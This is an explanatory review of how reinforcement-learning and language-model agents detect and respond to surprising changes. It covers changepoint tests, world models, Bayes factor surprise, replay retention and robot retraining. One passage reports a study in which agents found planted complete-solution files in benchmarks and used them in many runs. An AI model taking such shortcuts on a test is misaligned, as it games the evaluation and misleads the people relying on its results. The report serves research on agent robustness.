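Context Q-learning, a method by Padakandla and colleagues, records the current state, the reward and the next state at every step. A changepoint test looks for a point where the distribution of these records shifts, and checks whether the shift is larger than would be expected if the records were in random order. When the test detects a change, the agent switches to a separate Q-table, so it can return to the old one if the old conditions come back.

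In small random environments that changed after 1,000 of 2,000 steps, the test estimated that the change happened at step 1,001 on average with one exploration method and at step 987 with another. The test can therefore locate a change well, but these estimates don't include when it raised the alarm, so they don't show how quickly an agent could respond.

Detecting the change improved the agent's rewards. When the environment changed once, Context Q-learning earned an average of 366, compared with 287 for ordinary Q-learning. When the environment switched back and forth three times, the figures were 946 and 867. In a simulated traffic junction, Context Q-learning reduced the long-run penalty for queues from 1,400 to 1,100.

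Context Q-learning also requires the agent to be given outside knowledge of the order in which conditions will change, though not when they will change or what the new conditions will be like. If the agent is given that rush hour follows the quiet period, it switches from the quiet-period table to the rush-hour table at the next alarm. An unforeseen change, such as a closed lane, would send it to the wrong table.

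The method also needs enough data to tell a shift in the records from chance variation, and the number of possible records grows with the square of the number of states. The traffic junction has 324 states, so there are about 105,000 pairs of current and next state before counting the different costs.

The records leave out the action. When the mail robot moves from the mail room to room C, the move is ordinary if it uses the west door and strange if it uses the east door, but both produce the same record. If the robot learned to prefer the west door, the mix of records would shift even though the building had not changed. Padakandla and colleagues justify their test by assuming a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy keeps changing.

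Aljaafari and colleagues' detector, DEEDEE, needs even less. For each sensor, it calculates the average of a short window of readings and how closely the latest reading resembles the others. It then checks whether these two numbers are unusual together, compared with normal runs. DEEDEE improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average over strong competing detectors, with about 600 times less computation. Aljaafari and colleagues call it model-free because it does not estimate transitions. But it also does not use actions, so it could not distinguish the robot's two routes to room C. In OOD-RL-Bench, faults that depended on the agent's actions were among the hardest to detect.

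Context Q-learning chooses its actions without a model, so Padakandla and colleagues reasonably call it model-free. But its detector relies on a record of which states follow which. If that record also included actions, and the agent compared each new transition with it, the agent would in effect be using the counting model.

### Why waiting for reward can be too late

A test on rewards can detect a change only after it has affected them. In the warehouse this delay is expensive but not disastrous, because the agent loses some income each day and can recover once it detects the change.

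Even a test that responded to the first failed delivery would detect the mail robot's rattling wheel too late, because the wheel has come off by then. Lowering the test's threshold would not help, since the earlier rewards contain no evidence of the fault. The delay can be just as long when an agent receives its only reward at the end of a run, as in most reinforcement learning on language models.

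Unlike a reward test, a detector that monitors sound could respond to the rattle immediately. It might need only a record of normal noise levels, and it wouldn't have to predict the next sound from the robot's last action.

### What survives of the claim

The table applies four of these methods to the mail robot. The last column assumes that the agent records its actions and compares new transitions with the record.

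| Event | Scaled reward errors (UDE) | Value ensemble | Return distribution | Transition record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0-or-20 machine pays 10 once | no | no | yes | yes |
| The machine stops paying | after a delay | no | after a delay | after a delay |
| The robot enters a new room | by luck | usually | by luck | yes |
| The east door leads to room C | no | no | no | yes |

An agent can register a rare payment, a lasting loss or a new room without predicting which state comes next, so the strong form of the claim is wrong. The claim does hold for the door. Rooms B and C are equally familiar and lead to the same returns, so arriving in room C is strange only given the door the robot used. To register this, the agent needs stored information about where that door usually leads. It could store this information as counts, a set of demons or a list of past transitions, and it does not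 have to use it to choose actions.

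## Do model-free agents build hidden models of their own?

"Model-free" describes how an agent learns, not what it stores. A Q-table can store only values, but a neural network has many internal numbers between its input and output, and training can shape them in any way that increases reward. If predicting where the east door leads helps the mail robot get more reward, a network that learns only from reward errors might learn to predict it, even though nobody designed it to.

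### What counts as a hidden model?

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Li and colleagues propose stricter criteria for deciding whether a network has a world model that its designers did not build in. A researcher must be able to read a feature of the world from the network's internal activity with a simple function, usually a linear one. The same kind of function must fail on the network's input, since otherwise the network may only be passing the feature along. It must also fail on the output, since otherwise the task may have forced the network to represent the feature. Finally, changing the network's internal representation of the feature should change its behaviour to match.

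These criteria concern the current state of the world, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could meet all of them by representing which room the robot is in, without representing where the east door leads. In another way, the criteria are stricter than detecting surprise requires. Li and colleagues would exclude a lookup table that perfectly predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe, but the counting model is also a table, and it detects the courtyard.

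### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Some of the best evidence of prediction inside a model-free agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game over 250 million steps. Its network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

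The researchers guessed that a planning agent would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the agent's 32 numbers for the square. These probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board, and the predictions from the agent's numbers tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

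A plan that a probe can detect might still have no effect on behaviour, so Bush and colleagues tried changing it. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with trials that used random patterns.

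| Layer changed | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so the test was less varied than it sounds. Still, most of the gaps are large.

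The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Across 1,000 levels, the plan decoded by the probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as the updates went on. Early in training, the agent gained little from the extra time. The extra time reliably helped it solve more levels only once the probes could decode its plans well.

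The plan largely meets Li and colleagues' criteria and goes beyond them by predicting where boxes will move. But it covers only what should happen if the agent follows it, whereas a full world model would also predict the results of other actions. Another limitation is that the network's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

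### Must a capable agent contain a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model, whatever its training. Their agent receives a goal as well as its observations. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the corridor and then the office, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem applies to an agent that achieves every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability of success. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

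$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses a kind of bet. The mail robot, for example, could be given two goals to choose from. It can press a red button, then go through the east door 100 times and arrive in the courtyard at most $k$ times, or it can press a blue button, then make the same 100 trips and arrive there more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence where the door leads, so it should press the button for the more likely result. If the door leads to the corridor and the courtyard equally often, a good agent switches from blue to red when $k$ reaches about 50. If the door leads to the courtyard once in 100 trips, it switches when $k$ reaches 1. An observer can therefore work out the probability of reaching the courtyard from the buttons the agent presses, without looking inside the network.

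With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.015 for a probability of 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, and Richens and colleagues point out that an agent need not learn rare transitions. The model would still separate a strange arrival from a routine one. Its estimate for the rare courtyard could be anywhere from 0 to 0.025, which gives a surprisal of at least 3.7 nats, while the surprisal for the door that leads to either room equally often would be below 0.9 nats.

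An agent trained on a single reward usually doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The mail robot has no input for goals, so it cannot accept the bet. It always heads for the office in the same way, whether the door is reliable or random, so nobody could recover the door's probabilities from its policy. The proof requires the agent to master only a fairly small set of either-or goals, but few designers would reward a robot for goals like the bet on the door. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if it pursues only the immediate results of its next action.

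Real agents may not have to meet the conditions exactly. In a random simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers' agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Sokoban may encourage prediction for a similar reason, because every level sets a different task even though the reward stays the same.

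The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although an agent that chooses at random must have more than half the best possible chance of achieving each goal. Both versions of the theorem require transition probabilities that never change, so neither implies anything about how an agent responds to a lasting change.

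### A prediction is not a comparison

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it. To register an unexpected event, an agent has to keep its prediction until the next observation arrives and compare the two. The result must then affect something, such as an alarm or the agent's next action.

A network without memory cannot compare its earlier predictions with what it observes now. If a policy's only input is the current camera image, its internal activity in the courtyard is the same whether the robot came through the west door or the east door, and it keeps no prediction it made in the mail room. A recurrent network could make the comparison because its memory carries earlier predictions forward. But training on reward would encourage this only if reacting to surprises increased reward, and in ordinary Sokoban the walls never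 move.

Bush and colleagues tested their agent on levels where a new wall appeared partway through and blocked an obvious route. The agent dropped its plan and found another way. They interpret this as the agent recognising that the wall had made its plan invalid. The agent did respond to a conflict between its plan and the board, but it sees the whole board at every step, so it could have found the new route by planning again, without registering that walls don't normally appear.

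In another test, the researchers removed the player from the board, a situation the agent had never seen in training. The agent kept planning routes for the boxes as if it could still push them. In some of these levels the plan later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why. They did not look for a signal that marked either situation as abnormal, so the agent may have had one.

An engineer could add the missing comparison from outside the agent, using probes to read the planned box movements and triggering an alarm when a box moves differently. This would resemble the detectors that monitor a model-free policy, except that the predictions would come from the policy itself.

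### Language models have a head start

Language models learn to predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so they don't have to develop predictions during it. When a tool returns a list of files, the model can assign a probability to every token in the list, which makes the list's surprisal easy to calculate. But policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions, which don't include the tool's reply. The training formula doesn't compare that reply with the model's predictions.

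Raw surprisal would also be a poor way to detect unexpected events, as with the hundred-sided die. A random eight-digit order number always has a surprisal of 18.4 nats, while an odd file name with a probability of one in a thousand has only 6.9.

A language model can also notice an oddity by reasoning about it in words. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They left complete solutions to tasks where the agents would probably come across them. In terminal and programming tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh". In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as sending messages, it was a command whose description said it returned the complete solution. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The last column covers only runs where the agent saw the solution and did not use it.

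| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it | Never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 50.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 96.8% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 78.3% |

Another language model classified the agents' written reasoning and found no case of an agent ignoring such a file because it suspected a trap. Agents seldom said they preferred their own approach. On Terminal-Bench, a message asking the agent to reflect when it first saw the file raised use of the file from 37% to 53%. When agents found the file, they used it in 18% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest.

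These results show more clearly that the agents failed to act on the solutions than that they failed to register them. The classifier's only input was the agent's reasoning and actions over the next three turns, and the network may have registered the file without the agent mentioning it. Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because tool replies in training nearly always fit the agent's plan and the agent learns to look for what it asked for. They tried three kinds of additional training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and returned partway through a task, but none made the agents use the solutions more. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) similarly argues that few language-model agents meaningfully predict how their environment will respond, update those predictions as they go and use them to choose actions.

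Other tests separate noticing an anomaly from interpreting it or acting on it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) records whether an agent treats a faulty tool result as a problem, whether it changes its next action and whether it recovers. It also cites earlier findings that models tend to trust wrong results that carry no error message. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), models sometimes described an invalid checksum or an out-of-sequence value correctly but still concluded that nothing unusual had happened. The relevant comparison had only three cases per model.

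*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested detection directly. People and language models explored small grid worlds without reward, then entered a version in which one rule changed at some point. They had to report the earliest step at which the change was visible. People did better than all five models, which included o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison favoured people, because their score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. In a related task, models sometimes recognised that new observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but still based their predictions on the old rules.

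Newer models can do much better, depending on what they see. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, changed a clinic appointment's location after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when it received no further information, in 2 of 16 when a reminder linked to the original page, and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation screen showed the new location. In the first two conditions, it failed mostly because it didn't look again, like the Dyna-Q agent that never found the shortcut. An agent cannot be surprised by a change it has not observed. Its success in the third condition doesn't prove that it noticed a change, because it could have just used the latest value on the screen. In a second task, approving insurance claims after a policy limit had changed, Opus 5 checked the policy again without prompting and succeeded in all 10 cases.

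An agent that keeps notes between tasks can also carry an outdated fact forward. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) follows GPT-5.5 through a series of filing tasks in which the correct folder for one document changed without notice before the seventh task. The agent's note was still wrong in that task. In the ninth, the agent rechecked the available evidence and corrected only the folder in its note. It then used the corrected note for five later deliveries. A routine check could have produced the same correction, so this single case doesn't show that a failed prediction prompted it.

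## What should an agent do once it is surprised?

A strange event may be a fluke, which an agent should ignore, or the first sign of a lasting change, which makes its old experience misleading. If the mail robot leaves by the east door and arrives in the courtyard, someone may have moved a partition for the afternoon, or builders may have rearranged the rooms for good. The robot can't tell which from the first arrival alone. If it treats every fluke as a lasting change, it will keep discarding good knowledge, while the opposite mistake will keep it acting on outdated knowledge.

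*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) calculates how far a single observation should push an agent towards concluding that the environment has changed, or that the observation is just chance variation. In the paper's example, a friend comes to a coffee shop from work every day. Their arrival time varies with the traffic, so one early arrival means little. But if a new bridge opens on the route, the friend will arrive early from then on, and someone who only sees the arrival times can work out that something has changed.

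### How likely is it that the world has changed?

The calculation assumes that at every step there is a small probability $p_c$ that the world changes. If it does, the new conditions have nothing to do with the old ones, so the agent's best guess is its prior, the belief it held before it had any experience. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the probability that the agent's current belief gives to an outcome, and $P_{\text{prior}}$ the probability that its prior gives to the same outcome. Once the outcome has occurred, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the world has just changed:

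$$\gamma = \frac{p_c\,P_{\text{prior}}}{p_c\,P_{\text{prior}} + (1-p_c)\,P_{\text{old}}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $(1-p_c)\,P_{\text{old}}$ gives the form that Liakoni and colleagues use:

$$\gamma = \frac{m\,S_{\text{BF}}}{1+m\,S_{\text{BF}}}, \qquad S_{\text{BF}} = \frac{P_{\text{prior}}}{P_{\text{old}}}, \qquad m = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

The ratio $S_{\text{BF}}$, called the Bayes factor surprise, is large when an agent that knew nothing would have found the outcome much less strange. The agent forms two updated beliefs, one that adds the new outcome to everything it has learned and one that starts again from the prior and uses only the new outcome. Its new belief is a weighted average of the two, with weight $1-\gamma$ on the first and $\gamma$ on the second. Liakoni and colleagues prove that this average is exactly what Bayesian reasoning gives in a world that changes in this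 way.

Suppose the mail robot works in a larger building with 11 rooms and has used the east door 989 times, always reaching the corridor. It began with one imaginary visit to each room, so its prior gave each room a probability of 1/11. It now gives the corridor a probability of 990/1000, or 0.99, and every other room 0.001. The last three columns show the weight on starting afresh for three values of $p_c$.

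| Arrival | Current probability | Bayes factor surprise | $p_c$ = 0.001 | $p_c$ = 0.01 | $p_c$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Courtyard | 0.001 | 91 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

If the robot expects a change about once in 100 trips, then after a single arrival in the courtyard there is about an even chance that the building has changed. If it expects one change in 1,000 trips, the same arrival is probably a fluke.

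The robot can settle most of the remaining doubt by using the door again. With $p_c$ = 0.01, a second arrival in the courtyard raises the probability of a change from 48% to about 99%, because that arrival had a probability of 2/12 if the robot had restarted its counts and only 2/1001 if it had kept the old ones. If the second trip ends in the corridor, the probability of a change falls to about 7%. An agent therefore has little reason to make a drastic decision after one odd event when another observation is easy and safe.

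The Bayes factor surprise also handles the hundred-sided die better than surprisal does. Every roll has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, but the prior and the current belief both give each face a probability of 1/100, so the Bayes factor surprise is 1. The roll is therefore no evidence for or against a change, and the weight on starting afresh is $p_c$.

### What the agent has to know in advance

The agent needs a value for $p_c$, which it cannot get from one observation. Liakoni and colleagues tested what happens when this value is wrong, using a task in which an agent estimates an average that occasionally jumps. When the readings had little noise and the agents expected changes on 0.4% of steps, all the methods did much worse if changes were more common than that. When the readings were very noisy, a wrong value did less harm to most of the better methods.

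Exact Bayesian reasoning also takes a lot of computation, because every step adds another possible time for the last change and the agent has to keep a separate belief for each. Liakoni and colleagues developed three approximations that need less computation. One of them, which tracks 20 possible histories, came close to the exact answer in nearly all conditions. A simpler learner that forgets at a constant rate could not do well both just after a change and in the long stable periods between changes. A designer faces the same trade-off when choosing a Q-learner's learning rate.

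*Balancing New Against Old Information*, by Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, proposed an earlier rule that doesn't require knowing how often changes happen. The rule gives new data more weight when they are more surprising, and it beat every fixed learning rate in a similar estimation task. However, Liakoni and colleagues found that it never lets the agent become very confident, which helped right after a change but led to larger errors later.

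### Two swapped pictures

People seem to learn faster after a surprise. Xu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who had to find a goal picture by clicking through a network of 11 pictures. Each picture except the goal came with four buttons. Seven pictures formed a path to the goal, and the other three were traps that mostly led to one another. Someone clicking at random would have needed about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. Participants needed 118 on average the first time and fewer than 20 on each of the next four rounds.

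The researchers then swapped two of the pictures on the path without telling the participants, who needed 68 clicks on average in the next round. They had to relearn the right buttons for the swapped pictures, but they kept the rest of their knowledge. They still escaped from the traps and mostly pressed the right buttons at the pictures that had not moved.

To explain this behaviour, Xu and colleagues built the SurNoR (Surprise-Novelty-Reward) algorithm. It combines a model-free learner, which updates Q-values from prediction errors, with a world model that counts transitions. Novelty acts as an extra reward that draws the agent to rarely visited pictures while it searches for the goal. After every click, the world model calculates the Bayes factor surprise, using a prior of 1/11 for each picture, and converts it into $\gamma$. SurNoR then uses $\gamma$ in two ways.

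The world model multiplies its old counts for that picture and button by $1-\gamma$ before it adds the new transition. In the mail robot's case, a $\gamma$ of 0.48 would reduce 989 recorded trips to the equivalent of about 516. The model-free learner uses the same number to set its learning rate:

$$\rho = \rho_b + \gamma\,\delta\rho$$

Here $\rho_b$ is the normal rate and $\delta\rho$ is the most that surprise can add to it. When the researchers fitted SurNoR to participants' choices, the learning rate was 0.06 after an expected transition and more than eight times as high after a very surprising one. Suppose a door with a Q-value of 10 now leads to a worthless room. The value would take nine visits to fall below 6 at a rate of 0.06, but only one at a rate of 0.48.

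SurNoR explained people's choices better than 12 other algorithms, one of which chose at random. In the round after the swap, it did significantly better than a version with constant learning rates, which also adapted more slowly than people did. SurNoR predicted 56% of clicks in that round, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and 89% of clicks in the later rounds of each half of the experiment.

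In the fitted algorithm, participants' choices depended mostly on the model-free Q-values. The world model contributed little to planning and served mainly to detect surprising transitions. An engineer could copy this arrangement by using a Q-learner to choose actions and adding a small predictor that only adjusts the Q-learner's learning rate.

The experiment had only twelve participants, and SurNoR has 18 adjustable parameters, although the researchers scored each algorithm on participants whose data they had not used to fit it. The experiment also can't show that people calculate a Bayes factor. With a prior that treats all pictures alike, the Bayes factor surprise ranks transitions in the same order as surprisal and the state prediction error, so either could have produced a similar result.

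A faster learning rate would not solve the original courtyard problem either. The rate multiplies a reward prediction error of 0, so the value of the east door stays the same. The surprise would still weaken the world model's old counts and could prompt the robot to look again.

### When people know that a surprise is a fluke

In a different experiment, the sensible response to a surprise was to learn less from it. In *Brain signals of a Surprise-Actor-Critic model*, Liakoni, Lehmann and colleagues (2022) scanned people as they moved through a network of seven pictures to a goal. A given button normally led to the same picture, but on about 17% of moves participants landed somewhere unexpected. The researchers told them beforehand that such moves would occur and that the network would never change.

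Many of these odd moves resembled the robot's arrival in the courtyard. A model-free learner ran during the experiment, and the computer used its estimates to pick an unexpected picture with nearly the same value as the expected one. This kept the reward prediction error small while the state prediction error was large. Participants responded more slowly after odd moves than after normal ones, so they evidently noticed them.

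The surprise actor-critic, the algorithm that the researchers proposed for this task, uses surprise to slow learning down. The critic learns values as usual. A separate world model calculates the Bayes factor surprise, and the actor, which stores the preferences for each action, learns at the rate

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_A}{1+m\,S_{\text{BF}}}$$

where $\alpha_A$ is its normal rate and $m$ now depends on the probability of an odd move instead of a lasting change. The fraction $1/(1+mS_{\text{BF}})$ equals $1-\gamma$. With the figures from the east door, an arrival in the courtyard would cut the learning rate to 52% of normal, on the grounds that there is a 48% chance that the event was a fluke with nothing to teach.

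The evidence that people slow their learning in this way is weak. A plain actor-critic without any surprise signal explained choices about as well as the surprise actor-critic did, in the 21 participants who remained after two were excluded. The surprise actor-critic fitted the brain scans better than the plain one, but a hybrid model in which surprise has no effect on the actor's learning rate fitted them equally well. The scans are clearer evidence that a world model runs alongside model-free learning than that surprise slows learning.

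*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* provides more direct evidence. It measured the P300, an electrical brain response that grows with surprise. A larger P300 predicted that a person would learn more from an event in a setting where surprises signalled lasting changes, but less where surprises were one-off oddities. The brain seems to produce a similar signal in both settings and to interpret it according to what usually causes surprises there. An artificial agent needs similar background knowledge, because it cannot tell from a surprise score which setting it is in.

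### Discarding old experience

Besides adjusting its learning rate, an artificial agent can discard old experience, restart its world model, switch to a stored model, or stop and wait for a person. A frozen policy has fewer choices because it can't learn from the event unless someone turns its training back on.

Old experience is a particular problem for agents that learn from stored steps. Suppose an agent's memory holds 150,000 steps when its motors weaken. After another 10,000 steps, only about 6% of an even sample from the memory would be new, so the agent would still train almost entirely on steps recorded before the motors weakened.

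*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) compares three responses to this problem. A DreamerV3 agent first learned to make a simulated two-legged figure walk. Yang then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. One copy of the agent kept training with all its old experience. Another discarded all but the latest 10,000 steps of experience but kept everything it had learned. A third reset the part of the world model that predicts what happens next, and kept its policy and the part that interprets observations. The table gives the average return in each period after the change.

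| Change and period | All experience kept | Model restarted | Old experience discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors halved, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors halved, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept all its experience never recovered. Discarding the old steps gave the best results in all four rows, although in the later period its lead over restarting was within the variation between runs. Even the agent that discarded them earned far less than the walker's return of about 900 before the changes, but a body with half its strength may not be able to walk as well.

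Yang gave the agents a considerable advantage in this comparison by triggering both responses at the known moment of the change. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the agent had to detect the change itself by applying CUSUM to its world model's training error. The alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before it, and the agent recovered about as well as when it was told of the change. Yang did not run this test with the weakened motors. All the results come from one walking task and three runs per condition, which started from the same trained agent, so they provide little evidence of how often false alarms would occur over a longer period.

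Yang first tried using the model's surprise at each new step to trigger the alarm, but found it too weak and noisy to be reliable. Yang replaced it with the training error, which is available only while the agent keeps learning, so a frozen agent could not use the same detector.

### When forgetting does harm

Discarding experience hurt performance when the change was milder, because most of what the agent had learned about walking still applied. When Yang increased gravity by only half, the agent that kept its experience returned to a score of about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716.

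A simple calculation shows why the size of a change matters. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that estimates one number from $n_o$ old measurements and $n_f$ fresh ones. Every measurement has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the change has shifted the true value by $M$. The best estimate is a weighted average of the old and fresh data, in which the old data get the weight

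$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2 + \sigma^2/n_o + \sigma^2/n_f}$$

Suppose the mail robot has timed 1,000 trips along the corridor before a new carpet slowed it down, and 10 trips since. Times vary with a standard deviation of one second. If the carpet adds 0.1 seconds, the old trips should get 90% of the weight, because ten new trips are too few to give a reliable average. If the carpet adds a full second, the old trips should get only 9%. If the carpet adds 0.1 seconds but the robot has timed 1,000 new trips, the old ones should get about 8%, because the new trips are now enough to give a reliable average.

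The agent also needs to consider whether the old conditions will return. In the main experiments of this replay study, Yang and colleagues used the same walking task, with five runs per condition, to compare an agent that trained on its full history with one that trained only on its latest 10,000 steps. They also tested a memory designed to keep a broad mixture of past experience. The table gives average returns over the 90,000 frames after the change, or over the same period if nothing changed.

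| Condition | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps | Broad mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength halved and restored every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

A short memory helped after a permanent change and hurt when the old conditions kept returning, although the motors weakened by the same amount in both cases. It also lowered the agent's score by about 200 points when nothing had changed. The broad mixture did at least as well as the better of the other two memories in all three changing conditions, and nobody had to decide whether a change was permanent. But on a different simulated body, it gained less than the short memory after permanent damage and still lost a little when conditions alternated.

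After an alarm, an agent would more naturally clear its memory once than keep it short permanently. In another set of runs, clearing the memory once at the change gave a return of 425 after the permanent loss of strength, compared with 288 for the short memory and 220 for the full history. When the old strength kept returning, clearing the memory once gave 312, compared with 487 for the full history. A single wrong decision to forget can therefore lower the return substantially.

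The short memory lowered the return by 154 when the motors kept 60% of their strength, but raised it by 68 when they kept 50%. An agent would have to estimate the size of the change quite accurately to know whether forgetting would help.

In the study, noticing a change was easier than deciding how to respond to it. A detector that compared the agent's commands with the movement of its joints found the permanent halving of strength in all five runs, one episode after it happened. A rule then chose between the two memories, based on the estimated size of the change and on how well a step's age showed whether it was out of date. It chose the better memory in only three of those five runs, and in 19 of 24 runs counting other conditions as well. In one of the failures, the rule underestimated the size of the change. The rule also had the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers applied it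 after each run had finished.

With another learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, forgetting made almost no difference after permanent damage, possibly because the agent that kept its history was still doing well. When conditions alternated, forgetting lowered TD-MPC2's return by 123 and DreamerV3's by 191. A designer who can't tell whether the old conditions will come back has good reason to keep the old data, even if the agent stops training on them for a while.

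### Restarting a model or keeping several

Restarting the model is more drastic than discarding data, because it also removes knowledge that the change did not affect. In Yang's experiment, the restarted agent's return crashed a second time while the new model learned from scratch. The paper does not say clearly whether this agent also dropped its old experience. If it trained on the same mixture of old and new steps as the agent that kept everything, its much better performance later on is hard to explain.

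An agent can avoid some of this loss by storing the old model. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* describes an early method of this kind by da Silva and colleagues, which keeps a separate predictor and policy for each set of conditions. When none of the predictors is accurate enough, the agent creates a new pair and trains it only on data from after the change. The agent keeps its old skills but has to learn every new situation from the beginning.

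The Bayes factor extends to this case. Suppose the mail robot also has a stored model from weekends, when a barrier sends people from the east door into the courtyard. The weekend model gives the courtyard a probability of 0.9, the weekday model gives it 0.001, and a fresh start gives it 1/11. A single arrival in the courtyard favours the weekend model by a factor of about 10 over a fresh start and 900 over the weekday model, before the robot takes into account how common each situation is. The robot can switch to the weekend model at once and already knows how to behave.

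This advantage exists only if the old conditions return. Yang's comparison did not test this, because conditions changed only once and a stored copy of the old model would have been useless afterwards. Unlike Context Q-learning, a bank of models that identifies conditions from its prediction errors doesn't need to be given their order in advance. It does need a way to avoid creating a new model after every fluke, and a higher $p_c$ makes the agent quicker to create one.

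### Learning again on a real robot

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach tested a DreamerV3 agent that retrains itself after an alarm. They monitored the agent's errors in predicting observations and rewards. If either error went more than three standard deviations from its running average, the agent resumed training, using only experience from after the change. It stopped training when its reward, prediction errors and internal training measures had settled.

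A simulated walker with a weakened joint had mostly recovered within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. After one hind leg lost two thirds of its speed, a simulated four-legged robot took about four minutes on average to walk steadily again. In one run, this robot's walking never became steady, and the system eventually ended the attempt.

The researchers then put a policy trained in simulation into a real one-tenth-scale car. The prediction error jumped immediately, and the car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. It drove stably after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and its reward reached the level it had reached in simulation after about 40,000 steps. When they later put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip, the reward fell by about 20%, and the car learned to drive a little more slowly.

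The socks hardly changed the average prediction error. The error for the car's turning rate rose sharply, but averaging it with the errors for other variables hid most of the increase.

Domberg and Schildbach use the same example to justify leaving out old experience. They argue that a car that kept training on data from before the socks were added might keep taking corners too fast. This is plausible, but they did not test such a car. Given the results on walking, it could have done better after a small change or if someone had later removed the socks.

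### Stopping for a human

Retraining is riskier on a real robot than in simulation because the agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. The model car could crash safely only because it was small and in a laboratory. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a four-legged inspection robot with a damaged joint might need to learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet has no mechanic, so it may have to keep experimenting even at the risk of more damage. They discuss these cases but did not test an agent that stops.

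Whether an agent should stop depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the size of the surprise. Suppose the mail robot misses one delivery if it stops for an inspection and 50 if it loses a wheel. If an inspection would always prevent the loss, the robot should stop for a rattle whenever the probability that the wheel will come off is above 1 in 50. The Bayes factor surprise doesn't give that probability. It might show that the robot's sounds have almost certainly changed permanently, but the cause could be a loose wheel or a new bag of parcels, so someone has to know which sounds are dangerous.

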